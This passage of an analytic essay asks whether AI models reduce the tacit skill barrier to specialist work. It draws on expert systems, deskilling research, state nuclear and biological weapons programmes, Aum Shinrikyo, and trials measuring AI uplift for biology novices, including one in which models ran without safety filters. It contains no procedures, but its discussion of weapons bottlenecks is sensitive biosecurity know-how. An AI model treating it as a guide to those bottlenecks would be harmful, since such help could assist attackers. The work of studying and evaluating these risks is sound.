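Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who did long-term fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, thought that omissions like this followed a pattern. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she observed that the builders left out much of what they did when they described their own work, and that they took the same selective view of the work of the experts they studied. They preferred interviews to watching people on the job, and often relied on a single expert. Such an interview will probably capture how an expert reasons about a textbook case, but it may easily miss the telephone call to a colleague or the habit of distrusting one particular instrument, because the expert doesn't think of these as part of the skill. Forsythe held that the resulting gaps help explain why the systems failed in real settings, a problem the builders regarded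 as purely technical.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy objects that she focused too much on the engineers. Any formal notation commits its user to assumptions about what exists and how to reason about it, so some distortion would remain even if the engineers had watched everyone all day. The two explanations are compatible, and fieldwork can't really measure how much each contributed.

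Not every team behaved as Forsythe described. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Its builders began by analysing how a group of experts solved problems, and found that no single person had all the knowledge. Some engineers produced plausible designs but could not analyse them, while others mainly checked their colleagues' designs. The team assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so it built an assistant for engineers instead of an automatic designer.

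### Brittleness

Builders called a system brittle if it worked well on the cases its rules covered and failed badly just beyond them. Human experts usually get worse gradually as cases become more unusual, and they tend to notice when a case is unusual. A rule-based program had no general knowledge to fall back on. According to Bobrow and colleagues, systems like MYCIN also often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge, so they gave no warning when a case fell outside those limits.

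In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy noted that if a user told the medical expert system MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might well die of fluid loss first. McCarthy was not very worried, because a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

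Expert systems such as MYCIN and XCON were reliable partly because their users could recognise a silly answer and supply what the program had left out. The same software would have been less reliable in a novice's hands, but no evaluation of MYCIN or XCON measured how much less.

### Does packaging deskill work?

At the same time, sociologists were arguing about whether employers used technology to do without skilled workers. Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, started the modern argument with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They study what a craftsman does, move the thinking to an office, and divide what remains into simple tasks for people who are cheaper to hire and easier to replace. Deskilling in this sense means redesigning a job so that it needs less skill, which is also the goal of packaging an expert's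 workflow for novices.

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) examined one of the clearest cases, the automation of metal-cutting machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers could automate the tools in two ways. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. Similarly, the most successful guidance in Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment came from records of what experts did. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on a tape, replacing the machinist's know-how with explicit calculation.

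Industry chose numerical control, and Noble argued that an important reason was the wish to take control away from the shop floor. There were also technical reasons. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, wanted aircraft parts with shapes too complex for a machinist to cut by hand, so they couldn't be made by recording a machinist's movements.

The factory evidence fits Braverman's thesis only in part. Tapes contained errors, cutting tools wore down and pieces of metal varied, so somebody at the machine had to notice trouble and intervene before it ruined an expensive part. Noble found that firms that had hoped to run the machines with unskilled workers often still depended on experienced machinists. Numerical control moved part of the machinist's skill to programmers in an office, who also needed skills of their own. The rest was still needed at the machine, though the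 workers there sometimes had lower pay and less authority.

The sociologist Paul Attewell criticized the general deskilling thesis in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987). He argued that case studies of declining crafts could not establish a trend across a whole economy, and that managers want profits, which deskilling may or may not bring. Even when some jobs come to require less skill, the share of skilled jobs can rise. For example, if an insurance office has 90 routine clerks and 10 specialists, and software replaces 50 of the clerks, the share of specialists rises from 10% to 20%, even though no worker has gained skill and no remaining job has changed.

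Attewell's point is a good answer to Braverman, but it matters less here. The concern about novices with dangerous tools is whether a particular task now needs less skill, which can happen even if the average skill of the workforce rises. The machine tools case is more informative because employers had strong reasons to get rid of skilled workers, and many couldn't.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, describes how automation can erode operators' skills. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to specify. The operator does the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand get out of practice, and the unusual situations in which they have to take over require the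 most skill. Bainbridge concluded that a very reliable automatic system may require more investment in training its operators.

XCON's editors, who had learned the trade on easy orders, enjoyed spending their time on the difficult ones. A new editor at a company where the program did all the easy orders would have had to learn the trade some other way.

### Gains from AI assistants at work

Recent studies of AI assistants measure effects that the older debate mostly argued about. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 human customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The assistant had learned from past conversations, with extra weight on those of the best performers. It raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

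The gain went mostly to beginners. In a 2023 version of the paper, the gain was 34% for new and low-skilled agents, with minimal effect on experienced and highly skilled ones. In the 2025 version, the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

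This is fairly direct evidence that software can pass on some of what good workers know. It is limited, though, because the company had selected and trained these agents, managers supervised them, and customers would soon object to a useless answer. The assistant saved beginners a few months of learning, but the job doesn't take much longer than that to learn anyway.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) review the literature and find that less experienced or less skilled workers also tend to gain most from AI in consulting, legal questions, writing and programming. They mention one exception, a study in which Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya access to GPT-4 for advice. Owners who already had high revenues did better, while those with low revenues did worse.

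The Kenyan result deserves more weight than a single exception usually gets, because the participants were in some ways closer to a novice working alone. A support agent has a defined problem and a suggested reply, while a business owner has to decide what to ask, choose among several plausible suggestions, and carry one out with no manager to catch mistakes. The weaker owners may plausibly have chosen worse or asked worse questions. One study of business advice can't show whether the same would happen in a laboratory or in hacking, where a clear technical failure might prompt someone to correct a bad choice sooner than a slow month of sales would.

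### What users learn, and what they forget

Deskilling can also mean the loss of skill in people who rely on a tool. A related worry is that people who start with the tool never acquire the skill.

Shen and Tamkin tested this on 52 programmers, who had to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct solutions to both tasks. Everybody then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

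Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Those who delegated everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes. But each pattern included only a few people, and because they chose how to use the assistant, the more curious programmers may have scored higher anyway.

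The participants were new to the library, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study provides little evidence about people who have never programmed. It also tested knowledge within minutes of the task, so it can't show what participants remembered a month later.

More encouragingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when a technical fault took the assistant down, support agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction. This suggests that they had learned from its suggested replies. The results may differ because a support agent reads each suggested reply, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer reacts, many times a day, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without reading it.

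Experienced people may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

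That is a large drop in three months, perhaps suspiciously large for doctors with so much practice. The study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The review calls the result an early signal, and found no other direct evidence of such a loss. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that AI in early training improved doctors' later examinations, though they compared only six doctors, some trained with AI and others conventionally.

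Lost skill is a problem in itself for an employer or a patient, but matters less to someone who only wants a result once. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled non-technical consultants to do data-science tasks, but they could no longer do them once they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. This evidence suggests that a novice can produce specialist work without becoming a specialist, but still depends on the tool and is poorly placed to notice its errors.

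### Where the skill went

Packaging removed the need for skill in only part of the work. XCON removed it from checking routine orders, and MYCIN could have removed it from choosing drugs. The skill needed for the rest mostly moved to other people: the doctors who examined the patient, the maintainers who rewrote 60 rules a week, and the programmers who prepared the tapes for machine tools. In customer support, the package narrowed the gap between new and experienced staff, but the same company had hired and trained them all. None of these cases involved an outsider working without training, a supervisor or a maintenance team.

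Such an outsider might still succeed, because many of the skilled people around expert systems were there to make them dependable, and not every user needs a dependable system. Digital needed a correct configuration for every customer, year after year, as its products changed, so a program that went wrong on a quarter of orders was a serious problem. The same program would be good enough for somebody who needed one success, could try repeatedly and could tell at once which attempts had worked. That person also wouldn't need to keep the rules up to date for seven years.

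AI agents also take over some of the work that these people did. When an order was unfamiliar, a maintainer had to write a new rule for XCON, whereas an agent like the one in RAND's retest can try another approach by itself. For work on a computer, a novice would therefore probably need less skilled support than the record of expert systems suggests. That record is a better guide to work in which someone must examine something physical and describe it correctly before the software can help, as MYCIN's physicians did, or in which a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

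## Histories of weapons programmes

Several governments have tried to build a weapon from another country's plans. Their records show how much documents help people with money, trained staff and a strong motive. No government gave such plans to amateurs, so any conclusion about novices is an inference from how much trouble trained people had.

### Nuclear weapons from borrowed plans

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. After disarmament, the physics would still be in textbooks, but the skill of designing a working bomb would be lost when the designers died unless they had passed it on. After perhaps two generations, a country that still had all the documents would have to repeat much of the original work. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on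 the wartime American project, interviews with designers and the records of later programmes.

The wartime physicists expected design to be the easy part of building an atomic bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that one leading physicist advised another not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

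MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. In the late 1980s the United States had between fifty and seventy experienced designers. The laboratories had put much of their knowledge into simulation programs, but the designers said that knowing when to trust the results took judgement. One of them had tried to write a secret textbook on the subject and failed. By 2005, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the official in charge of the American stockpile thought that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus.

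Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need to train judgement was an argument for testing, so they had a reason to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, so their experience may not apply to cruder ones.

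The later programmes are a better test of how much documents help, because some began with a great deal of information and others with little.

| Country | Start to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description from a spy, but no experienced staff |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
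| France | 1955–1960 | Some staff who had worked on materials during the war, but not on design |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design |

The two countries that set out to copy the American bomb, the Soviet Union and Britain, both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the stolen information had not much reduced the experimental work. British planners in 1944 imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. Even the British veterans of Los Alamos had gaps in their knowledge, because each had seen only part of the work. American officials say that China later gave Pakistan a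 complete, proven design. One of them compared it to a recipe, which does not guarantee that the first cake will succeed, and by their account Pakistan still needed several years.

These durations are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi partly concede. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than the design, and most had fewer resources than the Americans. We can't tell how quickly the Soviet team would have finished if it had received the material along with the plans.

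Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to isolating the design work. It opened in 1952 with access to national stocks of material and to the files of Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until 1955. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in an American intelligence journal, argues from this case that explicit knowledge achieves little without experience. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures show mainly that new designs are risky. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill can pass only from person to person.

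Buying equipment did not make up for a lack of skilled people either. Iraq bought much of what it wanted from Western companies, had ample computing power and searched the open literature thoroughly. Its nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s and had produced no weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which explains some of the delay, but a shortage of skilled people hampered the rest of the work. Libya bought advanced machinery from a Pakistani-led smuggling network and left it in the crates because nobody there knew how to use it.

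Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it, which is a fair reading of the record. The states that persisted generally succeeded by spending money, hiring more people and repeating experiments until they worked. A novice can't do any of these on the same scale, so a barrier that delayed a government might stop an individual. But nearly all of these governments wanted a dependable arsenal, which is much harder to build than a single crude device. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a simpler route for a group that obtained the material. Experts disagreed about that route, and nobody was known to have tried it.

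### State biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues in her 2014 book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, that these weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations, however much a government spends. Living organisms respond to small differences in handling and surroundings, so the work depends heavily on experience. She thinks officials misjudged the difficulty by reasoning from nuclear weapons, whose spread governments try to stop mainly by controlling rare materials. Because biological materials and equipment have civilian uses and are much easier to get, officials assumed that biological weapons must be easy to make.

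Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess bioweapons, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described how long the scientists took to learn the work. The Soviet Union staffed a new institute in the 1970s with some of its best civilian virologists. Although experienced weapons scientists from another institute taught them, the virologists took about five years to learn the work. The American scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

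Her most useful case for judging written packages is a transfer between two Soviet institutes. The first developed a weapon and sent the second a sample and 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce it and failed. The developers then came to work there in person, and the institute succeeded after another three years, though its product differed from the original.

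The recipients were professionals in the same secret programme, so this is strong evidence that even experts can fail with a long and detailed document. It is weaker evidence that the developers already knew how to solve the problem. If they had, they should have solved it within months of arriving. Much of the five years apparently went into adapting the process to different equipment and a different place, which nobody knew how to do in advance. The goal was also to produce enough for an army, and a small group might not need that much.

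Vogel found a similar problem in open science when she studied the laboratory synthesis of a virus, published in 2002, which many people feared would serve as a blueprint for terrorists. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the experiment depended on one ordinary-looking step that some members of the laboratory did better than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year in New York learning that step and succeeded there, but could not repeat it at home. His colleagues suspected some difference in local conditions. Vogel complained in a 2013 talk, according to Patel's write-up, that threat analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that goes with it.

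Organisation mattered as well as individual skill. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that management and working relationships can decide whether a programme makes use of the expertise it has. Secret programmes make this harder by keeping staff apart, so a person with a problem may not know that a colleague has solved it. They also promote people for loyalty. In the podcast she says that Iraq replaced competent scientists with trusted ones, and that a dentist with no background in biology ran one of South Africa's facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head.

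Interviews of this kind depend on what people remember about work they did decades earlier. Interviewees may also exaggerate the difficulty of work they spent a career on, though hers usually played it down at first. One Russian scientist told her that terrorists would find such a weapon easy to make. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept adding things they would need to know, until he decided that it was not so simple. His first answer shows that experts' quick judgements, which threat assessments often rely on, can be too casual. But a list of requirements makes almost any project look daunting, so his second answer may have overstated the difficulty.

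### Aum Shinrikyo

The main case of a weapons programme outside government is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own laboratories. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult also had the most extensive biological programme discovered outside a state, but as far as is known, that programme killed nobody.

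The fullest study is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011). It draws on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the difference between the biological and chemical programmes to the kind of skill involved. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

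Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the biological staff had almost no relevant training. The head of the programme knew some biology, but not the kind he needed. The cult was also a very poor place to do research. Its paranoid leaders kept interrupting the work for other projects, and members went short of food and sleep.

Bad management can't be the whole explanation, because the chemists had the same leaders and the same need for secrecy but got further. The remaining explanations are that biology was harder or that the chemists were better at their jobs. Danzig's remark supports both, since the recipe he describes works only for someone with the right training. We can't tell which mattered more from one cult with one team in each subject. Either way, money did not make up for missing skill, and the chemical success came from trained people, not novices with instructions.

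Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that the cult carried on despite repeated setbacks. He counts only one other known comparable non-state attempt, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though some scientists dispute this. If the FBI was right, a specialist carried out the attempt that killed people, while the cult's near-beginners failed. This fits the tacit knowledge argument, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

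### Is biology becoming easier?

All of these programmes used the methods of their time. Since then, companies have begun to sell kits for common procedures, and researchers can pay a service to do work that they once had to learn to do themselves. Synthetic biology, a field that took shape in the early 2000s, set out to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr argued in 2009 that the field was in effect trying to remove one of the main obstacles to biological weapons, the need for tacit knowledge. They were more concerned about the long run than about the next few years. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, accepted that kits and services had reduced the skill needed for some techniques, but thought that others still required considerable experience.

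Both sides of the dispute use the same example, PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. Dennis says that when it was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Later the method came built into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a former student of hers found that only one part of the process was automatic, and that people still had to solve the problems the machine created. She says that kits cause similar problems, and that one scientist's solution often doesn't work in another's laboratory.

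These accounts are compatible. The machine removed the need for a rare talent, but its users still needed training, as Dennis says. A technique can become routine for thousands of students and technicians without becoming easy for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Its spread among students and technicians may matter more for security, because it enlarges the group of people who could do harm with a little extra help.

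*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) lists the claim that synthetic biology is reducing the skill needed to do biology as one of five "myths" about the field. It argues that policymakers have mistaken the field's stated ambitions for achievements. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, by the same researchers in the same year, points out that synthetic biologists have an awkward stake in the question. They make biology sound more dangerous when they advertise that they are making it easy, but reassuring officials that it still takes great skill means admitting that their engineering programme has not succeeded. Neither their promises nor their reassurances are therefore very good evidence, and it would be better to observe what people with different levels of training can do.

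James Revill and Jefferson take a middle position in a separate analysis. They agree that tacit knowledge still limits who can make such weapons, but they treat it as a limit that changes with technology and the ways people communicate. They want the bodies that review the biological weapons treaty to keep track of the limit. This seems to be the most defensible view of the older evidence, and it fits Collins's division of tacit knowledge into kinds that disappear once someone writes them down and kinds that persist.

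Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, when that barrier may hardly exist. Their main historical example is the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bomb attack in 2011. He had no formal expertise but completed a series of complex chemical tasks using written sources. Brent and McKelvey also review efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, and conclude that words can convey what makes such work succeed. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and judged the models' guidance accurate throughout.

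The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes do dangerous technical work from instructions, but not how many others tried and failed. The man also worked in chemistry, where Danzig too thought that recipes help a great deal. Biology is the harder test, and Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' biology answers without having novices carry them out. Accurate answers may not be enough, since the Soviet institute's 400 pages may have been accurate too.

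Their stronger point is that readers who get stuck can't ask a document for help, as they could in a conversation. The Soviet institute had to wait two years for people who could answer its questions. If an AI model can supply even part of that help, the old transfers are a poor guide to what people can now do with a written package. Trials with people working at the bench are needed to test whether it can.

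### Other reasons for so few successes

People often cite the rarity of biological attacks as their first evidence for a skill barrier. According to a University of Maryland retrospective, several prominent Americans predicted after the Tokyo attack and other events of the period that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. The attack they expected did not come, but that might be because hardly anyone tried. *The Germy Paradox* (2019), a series of essays on why states have made so little use of biological weapons, considers a taboo and the greater appeal of nuclear weapons as well as the lack of skill.

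What we can infer from the record depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose each serious attempt has a 30% chance of success. If only two groups try, both will fail about half the time, and the record will look reassuring. If 200 groups try, about 60 will succeed. Historians know of very few attempts outside states, so the record is consistent with either a high barrier or a moderate one that few people have tested.

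The histories are also missing some cases, partly because states can hide a success for a long time. Outsiders understood little of the enormous Soviet biological programme until scientists defected, and South Africa admitted to its nuclear weapons only in 1993. The best-run secret programmes may be the least likely to appear in the histories, which would make states look less capable than they are. The histories probably make terrorists look more capable than they are, because successful attacks are much easier to detect than abandoned attempts.

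It is also unclear how far poor organisation would hold back the next group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards it as a natural result of secrecy, and evidence from the programmes in Iraq and South Africa supports her view. But her interviewer worried that the next group might have a better manager, and the record doesn't rule that out. A very small group would also have fewer people to keep apart, although it would lack the range of expertise that the large programmes needed.

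None of these groups had access to an AI model. At an expert meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants said that general-purpose models can lower the barriers of knowledge and problem-solving for a wider range of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was doubtful in 2024, arguing that new tools need new expertise of their own, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024). She said that beginners can't tell whether they or the tool caused a failure, and may waste months on advice that the model made up. Models have improved a great deal since then, which has probably reduced the problem of made-up advice more than the difficulty of working out what caused a failure.

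There may be better historical evidence that is not public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies keep much of what they know about malicious actors and the bottlenecks they face confidential, to prevent misuse. Outside researchers therefore have to study AI's effect on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

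## Trials with novices in biology

Only a few studies have put novices in a laboratory to see whether AI helps them. The largest is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

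The five tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics (producing a virus from its known genetic sequence) using low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials and work out how to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they could not ask another person for technical help. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group each came from.

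Hong and colleagues had chosen their main measure in advance: success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both figures were lower than most people had expected, according to a survey of specialists and forecasters by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site gives these success rates:

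| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

More than half of the novices in the internet group learned cell culture with no mentor and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to recognise healthy ones by eye. Collins says that text conveys this sort of bodily skill poorly, but it seems that videos, practice and repeated attempts were often enough.

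Some novices were also much better than others. Nobody could attempt the third core task before succeeding at cell culture. If success at the second and third tasks had been unrelated, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual shares were roughly two to three times as high, so the same people must have tended to succeed at both. The best novices matter most for security, and an average success rate is a poor guide to what they can do.

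Even participants who completed all three tasks had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Participants never had to use the product of one task in the next.

### Why nine completions leave so much open

Only nine participants finished, so two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

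Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of completion (raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%), and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

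Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. Their statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and each participant their own ability. It also assumes that AI has similar, though not identical, effects on different tasks, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on the results of the others. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 10% of novices complete with the internet, that means about 14% with AI, and plausibly anything from 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

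The AI group also got further in tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because someone who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier stage. In a separate analysis that accounted for the order of the stages, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is less reliable than one that includes everybody, because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment.

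Faster progress could mean that more of the AI group would have finished in a longer trial. It could also mean that AI helps mainly with the easier stages. Extra time would then make little difference, because the hardest stage would still stop most people.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found a difference in the same direction. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common procedure with bacteria over about three days. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

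If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so it is hard to say what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the procedure was too easy to reveal much, since most people without AI could complete it. The trial by Hong and colleagues was instead too hard.

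### Hands, advice and questions

Participants in both groups of the larger trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than a written exchange. That seems plausible, but the ranking may understate how much participants valued AI as a whole, because it compares YouTube with each model separately and participants could switch between several.

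Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

The participants' conversations with the models support this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined a task in which participants had to make certain choices at a computer before they began the bench work. The models often gave wrong advice about these choices. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used choices that could have worked in their last attempt.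 Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Lack of bench skill may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than the original figures suggested.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose well may also have been better at bench work. Still, the reanalysis shows that part of the failure came from advice on a problem that needed no manual skill. This weakens the most natural reading of the trial, that the models knew enough and the novices lacked the manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect even if the novices had no more manual skill.

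### Novices who did worse than their tools

Novices gain far more from AI when all the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets that had expert results.

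The comparison with experts is less striking than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The ten people who did the written questions each answered many of them, alternating between working with and without AI, so those results may partly reflect the habits of a small group. But these details alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

In many cases, the AI models scored higher by themselves than the novices who were using them. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a user who can't judge its answers replaces one in five of them with a guess that is right 10% of the time. The user's score is then

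0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

The user would have scored higher by copying all of the model's answers. A specialist who overruled the model only when it was wrong would score above 60%. Users can also lose points before the model answers, by asking a vague question or leaving out necessary information.

On these written problems, the user had often become the limiting factor. The evidence from the laboratory trial is more mixed. Everyone in the trial had received four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, which supports the idea that users were the limit. But those who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Wrong advice could explain that, because asking a mistaken model more questions does not help much.

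Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and its users' skill. They may therefore underestimate what a more practised user could do. The two are also hard to separate, because using a better model well takes less skill. A vague question that produced bad advice in 2025 may produce good advice, or a request for more detail, in 2026.

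A novice can match a model's score on a written problem by copying its answer, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the experiment.

### Developers' trials with trained biologists

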